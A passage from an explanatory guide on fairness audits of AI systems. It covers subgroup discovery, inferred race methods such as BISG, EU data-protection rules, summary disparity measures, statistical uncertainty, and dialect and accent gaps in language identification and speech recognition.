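The bigger worry is that the X-ray model's score helped to define the groups. The group with the lowest accuracy consisted largely of images that the model classified as showing an enlarged heart. The model detected 98% of the enlarged hearts in this group but correctly identified only 2% of the normal ones, roughly as it would in any group selected for positive results. The figures imply that about 61% of these images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that classified every image as positive would also have been 61% accurate. A hospital could have measured how often the model's positive results are wrong without searching for groups.

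Other groups are harder to explain away. In a group where men with a high body mass index were especially common, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, give or take 10 points, compared with 47% overall. But the group is a cluster of similar images, and many men with a high body mass index fall outside it. Before acting on this result, an auditor should test these men as a separate group, on new images.

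The groups also depended on the image model used for the search. Switching to one trained on medical pictures produced different groups with gaps about as large. Four of the 15 groups were linked to lung disease, compared with none before. Nothing in the records explained some of the groups. The strongest associations were with how the image was taken, such as from the front or side, rather than with patients' demographic traits. Searching can suggest groups to check, but the evidence doesn't support using it in place of a list of groups chosen in advance.

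### Finding out who belongs to which group

The most direct way to learn which group people belong to is to ask them. This works well for traits such as ethnicity, which people usually define for themselves, although those who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. Annotators can also judge photographs or recordings. Their labels describe how a person looks or sounds, which may differ from how the person identifies but may also be closer to what affects the system.

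Existing records often contain only a proxy for the group being studied. NIST has no detailed data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth. It picks countries with little recent migration from other continents, because country of birth would be a poor proxy for ethnicity in France, Britain or the United States. Even simple fields contain conflicting entries. In the database that NIST searches, 0.2% of people have photographs with different recorded sexes, either because their self-reported sex changed or because someone made a typing error.

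When there is no record at all, auditors sometimes infer the group from names and places. (Researchers have inferred dialect in a similar way, from census data on where writers live.) The standard American method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

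probability of group r ∝ (share of people with the surname who are in r) × (share of everyone in r who lives in the area)

The results are then scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and an area is home to one in 10,000 Black Americans and four in 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each group gives a ratio of 0.6 to 1.6, so someone with that surname in that area has a 27% chance (0.6 / 2.2) of being Black.

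BISG needs a table of surnames by race and local population figures for each group. *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that few places outside the United States have both, and proposes a method that uses lists of names typical of each group instead.

### How inferred membership distorts a gap

Mistaken group labels usually make a gap look smaller, because each inferred group contains some members of the other. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 900 people in group A and 15% for 100 people in group B, and an inference method labels 90% of each group correctly. The people labelled B are 90 members of B and 90 of A, and their combined error rate is 10%. The people labelled A are 810 members of A and 10 of B, with a combined error rate of 5.1%. The measured gap is about 5 percentage points, while the true gap is 10.

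In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) prove a more general version of this result and show that the distortion can go the other way if the labelling mistakes are related to the outcome. Using North Carolina voters' self-reported race and local car insurance prices, they found that inferred race could make a gap either smaller or larger. *STRATA* (2025) cites research in which BISG misclassified about 15.1% of Florida voters and often labelled members of minorities in affluent areas as white. If the people still labelled as minority are poorer than the group as a whole, a difference due to income can look like one due to race. According to the same paper, such errors biased measured gaps in small-business loan approval rates by up to 43%.

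Auditors can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one group. Someone with a 27% chance of being Black then counts as 0.27 of a Black person and 0.73 of a white one. This is usually better than a hard label, but it can still hide a gap. Suppose every combination of surname and area is split evenly between two groups, whose error rates are 5% and 15%. The probabilities are exactly right, at 50% for everyone, but the method assigns half of every error to each group, so both appear to have an error rate of 10%.

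McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, measured this problem on voters whose race they knew. The true difference in Democratic registration rates between Black and white voters in North Carolina was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular method based on BISG estimated 24.1, while their own method, BIRDiE, which starts from the same probabilities, estimated 48.5. BIRDiE assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics. This lets it use differences between surnames to work out how race and the outcome are related. The assumption seems reasonable for party registration, but would fail for a speech recogniser that has trouble with particular surnames.

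An auditor who can't defend such an assumption can report a range. Xin and colleagues cite a proof by Kallus and others that inferred group membership generally determines only a set of possible values for the size of a gap. Asking even a small sample of people for their group also helps, because comparing their answers with the inferred labels shows how the mistakes are distributed.

### What the law allows

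European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, who needed the data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that exception (Article 10(5)) with a broader one (Article 4a), so older guides to the Act are out of date on this point.

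Article 4a covers providers and also deployers, the organisations that use a system, and it extends to AI systems that are not high-risk. Use of the data must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date measures such as pseudonyms.
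- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties seems to make it hard to share the data with an outside auditor, who may have to write tests for the organisation to run. The deletion rule makes it harder to repeat an audit on the same people after a model changes.

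Article 4a permits, but does not require, testing by deployers and testing of systems that are not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The permission took effect earlier so that these providers could prepare. European data protection law may also change soon. In October 2026 the member states agreed their position on a separate bill that would loosen it, as Tomas Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

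Xin and colleagues explain that in the United States, the federal Regulation B generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for credit other than mortgages, while another law requires them to collect it for mortgages. Regulators who suspected discrimination in car loans therefore relied on inferred race, beginning with a case against Ally Bank in 2013. Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and New York's guidance also allow for inferring race. Where the law blocks the collection of race, audits therefore depend on inference methods, which distort the measured gaps.

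### Matching the measure to the harm

The harm an error causes depends on how the system is used, so the right measure also depends on the use. A false positive can even benefit the person, as in one of NIST's examples, where a casino mistakes someone for a big spender and offers them free hospitality.

| Use | Measure for each group | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong "yes" costs people something, such as a loan | False positive rate | People for whom "no" is right |
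| A wrong "no" costs people something, such as treatment | False negative rate | People for whom "yes" is right |
| Staff read the score as a probability | Calibration | People with about the same score |
| Staff work down a ranked list | Ranking quality | Pairs of one positive and one negative case |
| The system writes down speech | Word error rate | Words the person spoke |

Error rates depend on the threshold, so an auditor should measure them at the threshold the system will use. NIST applies one fixed threshold to everybody, because a working system usually cannot adjust the threshold for the person in the photograph.

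Ranking quality doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it popular with researchers but risky as the only measure. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. If a model scored every member of group B ten points too low, the ranking within B, and so its AUROC, would stay the same, but B's members would rank lower in a list shared with other groups. They would also fall below any fixed threshold more often. In one of the groups that Bissoto and colleagues found, the AUROC was 0.82, close to 0.86 for the whole test set, but the model detected only 15% of the enlarged hearts.

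Checking calibration takes more data than people often expect, because the auditor has to do it at several levels of the score. If a group of 100 people is divided into ten bands, each band has about ten people, which is too few to tell whether a predicted rate of 20% is right or the true rate is 40%.

The word error rate is the number of words that a speech recogniser replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words. It gives every word the same weight, so writing "fifty" for "fifteen" in a prescription counts the same as dropping an "um". When certain words matter most, an auditor can count errors in them separately.

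### Summarising several groups

An auditor comparing two groups can report both rates, but most audits of eight or more groups also give a summary figure. Fairlearn can report the difference or the ratio between the best and worst groups. NIST uses two other measures, both required by ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, an international standard for biometric tests. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average difference between two groups' rates divided by twice the average rate, and it runs from 0, for equal rates, to 1. Some versions include each group's zero difference from itself, which gives lower values. NIST's other measure is the highest rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates. For four groups, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of their rates.

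Three invented systems show how these measures can disagree:

| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates in four groups | 1%, 1%, 1%, 4% | 10%, 10%, 10%, 13% | 1%, 4%, 4%, 4% |
| Difference, worst minus best | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Ratio, worst to best | 4 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Worst-group error | 4% | 13% | 4% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Maximum over geometric mean | 2.83 | 1.22 | 1.41 |

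System X is better than Y for every group, but Y looks fairer on the ratio, the Gini coefficient and the maximum over geometric mean. More worryingly, changing X into Z would make the system worse for two groups and better for none, yet both measures in the ISO standard would improve. These two measures describe how evenly errors are spread but not how many there are, so an audit that uses them should also report the error rates.

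Ratios also depend on whether the auditor counts errors or correct answers. In system X, the worst group has four times the error rate of the others but 97% of their accuracy. The ratio of errors is usually more informative when errors are rare, but it can require dividing by zero if a small group happens to have no errors. The geometric mean has the same problem.

Any measure that uses the worst group's result tends to exaggerate differences in small samples. Suppose the true error rate is 10% in each of ten groups of 100 people. By chance, the observed rates will usually range from about 5% or 6% to about 15%, and the average difference between the highest and the lowest is about 9 percentage points. Adding more small groups to a test tends to widen the measured gap, even if the system is equally accurate for every group.

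### When groups differ because their cases differ

Suppose a clinic predicts an illness from a blood test that comes back either normal or raised. In both groups of patients, a normal result means a 5% chance of being ill and a raised result means a 60% chance. The best possible prediction from this test is "yes" for a raised result and "no" for a normal one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
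| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a raised result | 200 | 500 |
| Patients who are ill | 160 | 325 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 77.5% |
| False positive rate | 9.5% | 29.6% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 7.7% |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and no other way of using the same blood test would be more accurate for either group. But accuracy is more than 10 points lower in group B, because more of its patients have the result that is harder to interpret. The false positive rates also differ, as they did for the calibrated tool that predicted reoffending. A group's case mix, meaning its proportions of easy and hard cases, can produce gaps even when nothing is wrong with the model.

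Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use cases like this to argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. They recommend adding a controlled comparison, in which the auditor reweights the cases so that the groups match in some respect and checks whether the gap remains. In the clinic, counting each of A's raised results 2.5 times and each normal result 0.625 times gives A the same mix as B. A's accuracy then falls to 77.5%, so case mix explains the whole gap.

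What the auditor should match depends on how the groups differ. The table gives Pfohl and colleagues' four basic situations, with invented examples.

| How the groups differ | Example | Matching that removes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Features differ, but the same features carry the same risk | One group has more raised blood tests | Match the features |
| Base rates differ, but ill people have the same symptoms in both groups | An outbreak has hit one group | Match the true outcomes, if the model doesn't use group membership |
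| The same features carry different risks | The same income goes with more defaults in one group, whose members have no savings | Match the risk scores, if the model is the best possible for each group |
| Base rates are equal, but the condition looks different | A rash is harder to see on darker skin | Match the risk scores, on the same condition |

Auditors seldom know for certain which of these they face, but the comparison gives some evidence. Pfohl and colleagues tried it on US census data with two prediction tasks. For predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, differences in the features explained much of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups, and adding group membership as an input helped only a little. For predicting enrolment in public health insurance, differences in the features generally did not explain the gaps, and adding group membership improved predictions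 for nearly every group. So people with the same features seem to have different chances of enrolment depending on their group, much as the same test score meant different things in the college example.

A controlled comparison can also hide a model's faults. Suppose a developer had collected few raised blood tests, and the model handled them badly for everyone. B would get more wrong predictions because more of its patients have raised tests. The gap would still vanish after matching, even though better training data would have reduced it. Pfohl and colleagues give this warning themselves. The method is also uninformative when the features almost reveal the group, as some medical images do. Hardly anyone outside the group then resembles its members, so the reweighting compares the group with itself and shows no difference. Even when case mix explains a gap, patients in B still get more wrong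 answers, and this may be because the clinic used a worse blood test than it could have bought.

Missing data can also hide poor calibration. A bank, for example, knows about repayment only for the people it lent to. If the chance of appearing in the files depends on both the outcome and people's features or group, a model can be well calibrated for every group in the files but badly calibrated among all applicants. An auditor cannot detect this from comparisons within the files without knowing how people got into them.

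A face recognition search is also more likely to return a false match when the database contains more people who resemble the person in the photograph. The largest of the eight groups in NIST's database has nearly nine times as many people as the smallest, and NIST warns that its false positive rates for searches do not apply to other databases.

### How certain is the gap?

A test on a sample of people gives only an estimate of the gap. Suppose a system makes 45 errors among 900 people in one group and 10 among 100 people in another. The error rates are 5% and 10%, and the gap is 5 points. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, from samples of n₁ and n₂ people, is

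1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The margin of error here is about 6 points, so the interval around the estimated gap of 5 points runs from −1 to 11. If auditors repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap. The data are compatible with no gap and with one twice as large as the estimate.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If the auditor tested 9,000 people in the larger group instead of 900, the interval would hardly change. If the auditor tested 1,000 people in the smaller group and found 100 errors, the interval would shrink to between about 3 and 7 points. A test set with the same proportions as the population is therefore inefficient for measuring gaps, and an auditor with a fixed budget should usually include more people from small groups than their share of the population.

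To estimate a single group's error rate of around 10% to within 2 points, an auditor needs about 860 people. Estimating a false negative rate takes a larger sample, because only people who have the condition can be used. If 5% of the group have it, finding 860 of them means testing about 17,000 people. Even a large study may therefore contain very few of the relevant cases. Bissoto and colleagues, for example, had 1,696 X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, but could estimate the detection rate for enlarged hearts among them only as 39%, give or take 25 points.

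The simple formula fails when errors are very rare. If a system makes no errors among 20 people, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. Wilson's interval, which Bissoto and colleagues used for their error rates, runs from 0 to 16% in the same case. That range reflects the uncertainty in such a small sample much better.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Ten recordings from one speaker are less informative than one recording from each of ten speakers, because a recogniser that does badly on a voice will probably do badly on every recording of it. If the correlation between errors on the same speaker's recordings is 0.3, then 1,000 recordings from 100 speakers, ten from each, provide only about as much information as 270 independent ones. The auditor should count speakers as well as recordings, and can calculate a confidence interval that accounts for this correlation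 by repeatedly resampling whole speakers.

### Many comparisons and small groups

Even when there are no gaps, about one comparison in 20 will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the interval for the gap between the groups of 900 and 100 people would widen to −4 to 14 points. The correction protects developers from false accusations but makes real gaps in small groups much harder to confirm. A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, and suits an early search whose findings will be rechecked on new data. Either way, the auditor has to report how many comparisons they made, including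 those that showed no significant gap.

Pooling can help when several small groups are related. Merging them completely, as NIST does with neighbouring countries, gives a larger sample but hides any differences between them. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the average of related groups, and moves it further for smaller groups. Suppose a speech recogniser fails for 12 of 60 speakers of one local dialect, or 20%. Related dialects average 10%, and their true rates typically differ from that average by about 4 points. The sampling error for 60 people is also about 4 points, so the partially pooled estimate is roughly halfway between the two rates, at 15%. With 600 speakers and the same failure rate, it would be 19%. Partial pooling gives better estimates on average, but it is least reliable for a group that differs greatly from related groups, which may be the group an auditor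 most needs to find. Auditors who use partial pooling should therefore report the unpooled rate as well.

Small samples also make it easy to mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of equality. If the true error rates are 5% in one group and 10% in another, a test on 900 people from the first and 100 from the second will produce a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero only about a third of the time. Most such audits could therefore report "no statistically significant difference" for a system that fails one group twice as often as the other. The same phrase appears in UK police tests of face recognition. The result can also depend on the choice of statistical test. For 45 errors in 900 people and 10 in 100, three standard methods give p-values of about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.11, so two auditors with the same data could disagree about whether the gap is significant.

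It is more useful to decide beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable, as Microsoft's standard requires, and then look at the whole interval. Suppose the limit is 8 points. The test with 100 people in the smaller group has an interval of −1 to 11, so it can't show that the system meets the limit, even though the gap may not be significant. The test with 1,000 people has an interval of 3 to 7, which shows that there is a gap and that it is probably within the limit.

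## Language identification and speech recognition

A language identifier is a program that names the language of a text. Most identifiers add up evidence from short runs of letters, such as "ing" for English and "sch" for German. Identification is usually the first step in a longer process whose later steps handle only one language. For example, an analyst measuring opinion in English tweets first discards every tweet that the identifier does not label as English.

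An error in language identification affects every later step. If the identifier wrongly discards a tweet, the results contain no trace of it, whereas a misheard word stays in a transcript, where somebody may notice it. The tweet's author probably never used the identifier and cannot know that it failed. An auditor who tests only the later programs, on the text that reached them, will also miss the loss.

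### Tweets in African-American English

African-American English is a dialect that millions of people in the United States speak, though not all Black Americans speak it and not all its speakers are Black. Writers on social media often spell it as it sounds, with "den" for "then", and use words such as "finna", meaning "about to". Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" A popular free language identifier, langid.py, labelled it as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence, perhaps because "af" and "den" are both everyday words in Danish. Ignoring the tool's less certain answers would not have prevented this error.

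Testing this on a large scale takes many tweets in the dialect, and Twitter did not record its users' race or dialect. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, started with 59.2 million public tweets from 2013 that carried a location. They looked up the racial makeup of the census area that each tweet came from, typically home to between 600 and 3,000 people, and averaged it over all of an author's tweets. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each of four census categories (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian) its own table of word frequencies and treats every tweet as a mixture of the four. The model assigns each word in a tweet to a category k by this rule, leaving out some small corrections:

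probability of k ∝ (frequency of the word in k) × (number of the tweet's other words in k + 10 × k's share of the author's neighbourhood)

The neighbourhood therefore counts for as much as ten words. The algorithm runs through all the tweets 300 times, updating the word frequencies as it goes. In the finished model, the spelling "talmbout" ("talking about") was about 810 times as common in the Black category as in the others. If that is the only word in a tweet from a neighbourhood where 10% of people are Black, the starting odds of 1 to 9 that the tweet belongs to the Black category are multiplied by 810, giving 90 to 1. Words can also outweigh the neighbourhood in the other direction, so a tweet in standard English from a mostly Black area may not count as dialect.

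Blodgett and colleagues kept the users whose language was at least 80% in the Black category, and called their 830,000 tweets AA-aligned. They built a white-aligned set of 7.3 million tweets in the same way. Of 31 spellings that linguists had already linked to the dialect, 30 were at least as common in the Black category as elsewhere. Three of the dialect's grammatical constructions, such as "I be tripping", were 9 to 14 times as common in the AA-aligned tweets. These checks suggest that the sets capture the intended kinds of writing. But they contain the most typical examples of each kind, so a gap between them probably overstates the gap between Black and white users in general. The comparison also has the usual problems of inferring group membership.

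langid.py labelled 13.2% of tweets in the AA-aligned set as not English, compared with 7.6% in the white-aligned set. Twitter's own tool assigned no language to many tweets. If those count as failures, it failed to recognise 24.4% of the AA-aligned tweets and 17.6% of the white-aligned ones as English. The researchers read 300 of the tweets that the tools had rejected and found only three that were clearly in another language. SyntaxNet, a program for analysing grammar, also did worse on AA-aligned tweets. In a test on 200 tweets that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found 64% of the grammatical relations in AA-aligned tweets and 80% in white-aligned ones.

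These comparisons mix the effects of dialect and length, because short texts are harder to identify and the two sets differ in length. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore sorted tweets into four bands by number of words and drew 2,500 from each set in each band, 20,000 in all. They ran three tools on these tweets in 2017, and for a fourth, Twitter's, they used the labels Twitter had attached in 2013. The table shows the percentage of tweets that each tool recognised as English, with AA-aligned tweets first and white-aligned second.

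| Words in the tweet | langid.py | IBM Watson | Microsoft Azure | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 68.0 / 70.8 | 62.8 / 77.9 | 87.6 / 94.2 | 54.0 / 73.7 |
| 6 to 10 | 84.6 / 91.6 | 91.9 / 95.7 | 98.5 / 99.6 | 87.5 / 91.5 |
| 11 to 15 | 93.0 / 98.0 | 96.4 / 99.0 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 95.7 / 96.0 |
| More than 15 | 96.2 / 99.8 | 98.0 / 99.6 | 99.5 / 99.9 | 98.5 / 95.1 |

Twitter's tool had a gap of almost 20 points on the shortest tweets. The gap nearly disappeared at 11 to 15 words, and on the longest tweets the tool did better on the AA-aligned set. For langid.py, the gap on the longest tweets was still 3.6 points. It rejected about 95 of the 2,500 AA-aligned tweets but only about 5 of the white-aligned ones.

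Matching tweets by length isolates the effect of dialect, but length still matters because about 42% of all AA-aligned tweets had five words or fewer, the range with the worst results.

### What the lost tweets do to a count of opinions

Among the shortest tweets, Twitter's tool labels 54.0% of the AA-aligned ones and 73.7% of the white-aligned ones as English. An analyst who keeps only the tweets labeled as English would therefore retain AA-aligned tweets at 0.73 times the rate of white-aligned ones. Blodgett and O'Connor conclude that opinions from African-American speakers will appear 27% less often than they should, relative to white opinions.

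Losing tweets usually distorts a percentage less than a count. Suppose each group posts 1,000 short tweets about a proposed law, and 70% of the AA-aligned tweets and 30% of the white-aligned ones support it, so true support is 50%. The analyst keeps 540 AA-aligned tweets, of which 378 are supportive, and 737 white-aligned tweets, of which 221 are supportive, and reports support of 47%. If the two groups had agreed about the law, the percentage would have been right despite the lost tweets. Collecting ten times as many tweets would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the 47%.

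The damage is greater when the number of tweets matters. If a health agency watches for a sudden rise in tweets about an illness, and the illness spreads first among people who write in the dialect, the tool will miss almost half of the short tweets that could have alerted the agency.

### Two early repairs

Blodgett and colleagues corrected langid.py by combining it with their own model. If langid.py labels a tweet as English, the combined system keeps that label. If langid.py labels it as another language, the system changes the label to English when the Black, white and Hispanic word categories together make up at least 90% of the tweet. This works because the fourth category, though named after a census group, had turned out to hold mostly foreign words.

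On tweets from 2014 that the model had not seen, the share of English tweets that the system recognised rose from 80.1% to 99.5% for AA-aligned tweets and from 96.8% to 99.9% for white-aligned tweets. This cut the gap from almost 17 points to less than half a point. However, the researchers picked the AA-aligned test tweets with the same model that makes the correction, so a near-perfect score was almost guaranteed. The result for all 2.2 million tweets is better evidence. The system labelled an extra 5.4% of them as English, and in the samples that the researchers checked by hand, every tweet it labelled English was English. The correction therefore recovers a lot of lost text, but this result doesn't show how much of that text comes from dialect speakers whom the model would fail to identify.

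Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*, built a new identifier instead of correcting the output of an existing one. They trained a neural network that works letter by letter, on a new dataset that deliberately included dialects and text that mixes languages. In a case study of health tracking on Twitter, it substantially increased the amount of text available from under-represented populations. This approach needs examples of the dialect itself, whereas the first repair needs census data that links the dialect to places. Few countries have such data, and only for a few dialects.

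### Newer benchmarks

Recent tests compare languages more often than dialects of English, so the figures for African-American English describe tools that are now about ten years old. The newer tests do show that the general problem has survived. They report two rates for each language. Recall is the share of texts in the language that the tool finds, and precision is the share of texts with that label that really are in the language. The F1 score combines them:

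F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers usually average F1 over languages, not over texts, so that a small language counts as much as English.

In *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages. Most earlier tests used clean text, such as professional translations. GlotLID, a widely used language identifier, had an average F1 of 96.5% on one such collection and 68.6% on the web text, counting only the languages it covers. The best score on the web text was 79.3%, from CLD2, an older tool that covers only 68 of the 109 languages. Some of the difference between clean and web text comes from the choice of languages and from lines with more than one defensible label, especially in Arabic. But the web test may also be too easy, because the researchers used existing identifiers to find candidate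 lines, so text that no tool recognises was unlikely to be included.

When cleaning the data, the researchers used langid.py to remove stray English lines, but had to exempt five languages, including Nigerian Pidgin, because the tool wrongly labelled too many of their lines as English. A decade earlier, the same tool had made the opposite error, labelling text in an English dialect as foreign.

General-purpose language models were not a way round the problem. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, came close to GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages, with an F1 of 91.8% against 93.5%. On African languages it scored 66.6% against 90.6%. (GlotLID had an advantage here, because its training data and the test data probably both included Bible translations.)

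Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, collected sentences that native speakers or advanced students judged correct in both of two closely related languages. For example, "Je to obrovský problém" means "It is a huge problem" in both Czech and Slovak. GlotLID labelled 83% of the shared Czech and Slovak sentences as Czech, and 97% of the shared Portuguese and Galician sentences as Portuguese. Both labels are correct for such a sentence, but the smaller language loses text that its speakers could have written.

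Training for low average error encourages this, as it did with the college's shared cutoff. If nine out of ten people who write a given sentence are writing Portuguese, a tool makes the fewest mistakes by always labelling it Portuguese. The tendency isn't universal, since another tool, fastText, labelled 62% of the Czech and Slovak sentences as Slovak, the smaller language.

Unfamiliar spelling caused even bigger failures. When Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian text into Latin letters, the F1 scores of three of the four tools fell from nearly perfect to zero. Many people type these languages in Latin letters on a phone or an old keyboard. Their messages may be less regular than the automatically converted text, but that probably wouldn't make them easier to identify.

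A different design may help with dialects and rare languages. Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, give each language its own table of word fragments and their probabilities. To identify a text, their program finds the most probable way to divide it into fragments under each table, multiplies the fragments' probabilities, and picks the language with the highest result. Adding a dialect means adding a table without retraining the others, so data from a large language can't change the parameters of a small one. On a test of closely related varieties, the program's average F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.53 for fastText. Its accuracy was 69% with five training examples per language and 89% with 25. But fastText performed better on heavily misspelt text.

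### Why rare languages drown in other people's text

Companies and researchers who train language models collect text from the web and use an identifier to sort it by language. Most of what they collect is in a few big languages, and this makes precision collapse for small ones, even if the identifier is very accurate. If a language makes up a share w of the web, and the identifier has recall r and false positive rate f, then

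precision = w × r / (w × r + (1 − w) × f)

Suppose a language accounts for 1 in 10,000 web pages, and an identifier detects it with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Among a million pages, 100 are in the language, and the identifier finds 95 of them. It also wrongly assigns that label to about 1,000 of the other 999,900 pages. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 pages it labels as that language are correct, a precision of about 9%. On a test set in which half the texts were in that language, the same identifier would have a precision of 99.9%.

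To reach a precision of 90% on the web, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.001%. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GlotLID averaged 0.006% over 1,351 languages. With the same recall of 95%, that gives a precision of roughly 61% for a language with 1 page in 10,000, and 14% for one with 1 in 100,000. The true figures depend heavily on whether the language has a large related language, because most of the mistaken pages come from such languages.

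Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, used GlotLID to sort more than ten years of web text by language. They warn that pages from a related larger language sometimes make up more than 90% of the text collected for a small one. For each language, they listed words that are common in it and rare elsewhere, then counted the pages that contained none of them. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, these were more than 10% of pages. They removed such pages from those languages, except where the web address suggested that the label was right. This exception helped English-based pidgins, among others, whose lists of distinctive words were too short and strict. In an audit of three languages, precision had risen by almost 30% in some cases.

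The obvious alternative is to require higher confidence, but this lowers recall. Some earlier collections kept only pages that the identifier labelled with more than 70% confidence, whatever the language. Identifiers give lower confidence scores to text in languages with close relatives, so a single cutoff removes more genuine text in those languages. Penedo and colleagues instead set a separate cutoff for each language, between 0.3 and 0.9, based on the spread of its scores. They chose this rule after training test models on nine languages. For Swahili, a cutoff of about 0.3 worked best, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages.

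A language model trained on a contaminated collection learns much of the wrong language under the small language's name. After cleaning, the remaining text often comes from a very narrow range of sources. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, more than half of the pages came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because many of these languages have little else online, and partly because identifiers for many languages are trained on Bible translations and so recognise scripture more easily than conversation. An identifier trained on the resulting collections will have the same bias.

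Text in English dialects can be excluded for a different reason. FineWeb, the English collection that FineWeb2 complements, accepts a page only if a language identifier gives English a score of at least 0.65. FineWeb2 starts from the rejected pages and leaves out English. A dialect page that scores 0.5 for English could therefore end up in neither collection, or in the collection for another language. The results by tweet length suggest that this is uncommon for whole pages, which are much longer than tweets, but a page can be correctly identified as English and still score below 0.65.

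### Speech recognition

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known measurement of a gap in speech recognition, and Microsoft cited it when reviewing its own testing. The study compared systems from five large companies on recorded interviews and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The companies have since replaced those systems, so these figures don't measure the current gap.

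More recent work on Appalachian English traces the errors to particular sounds. The Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* (2026) summarises a study by Lai, van Hell and Lipski, who compared people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading aloud. The recogniser got fewer vowels right for the Tennessee speakers, and half of its errors on their speech came from a regional shift in how people pronounce vowels. A brief check with a newer type of system suggested that these errors persist. Lai later looked at interviews with the same speakers. Recognition errors were still tied mostly to the vowel shift, even for those who said they adjusted or suppressed their accent, perhaps because people can change the words they notice but have little conscious control over their vowels. If so, some users who work hard to be understood by a voice assistant benefit little from the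 effort.

Other recent results are more reassuring. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested speech models (language models that accept recorded speech directly). Two of them transcribed six accents with word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%, and neither did systematically worse on any accent. But the voices were synthetic, and their accents may have been milder than those of real speakers. When asked to name the accent, the models answered "mainstream US English" 171 times out of 180, though they may just be bad at naming accents.

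The gaps are larger between languages. *AfriVox* (2026) found that speech models perform substantially better on some of the African languages they officially support than on others. Further training of one model on three Nigerian languages cut its word error rate by up to 54%. A reduction that large suggests that much of the original error came from a lack of suitable training data rather than from any inherent difficulty of the languages.

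Groups whose speech is transcribed equally well can still be treated unequally at a later stage. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) examined programs that screen people's speech for signs of cognitive decline. The speech recognisers showed no significant difference in word error rate between monolingual and multilingual English speakers in the UK. Yet the screening programs wrongly flagged healthy multilingual people more often, with odds of a false positive about 3.3 times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 5.3). This was a pilot study, so it may have missed a real difference in transcription.

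### When a program scores the speaker

Employers and schools increasingly use programs that judge speech as well as transcribe it. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) describes companies that score job candidates' recorded answers for clarity, keywords or sentiment, and schools that use voice software for oral reading tests. Schlosser's *Accent bias* (2026) reports a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script.

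Because the script was the same, a correct transcript would have been identical for every speaker. The difference must therefore come from how the speakers sounded or from mistakes in recognising their words. In a test of spoken English, the examiner may want to measure pronunciation, so a lower score isn't necessarily an error. A lower score is much harder to justify in an interview for a job where accent doesn't matter.

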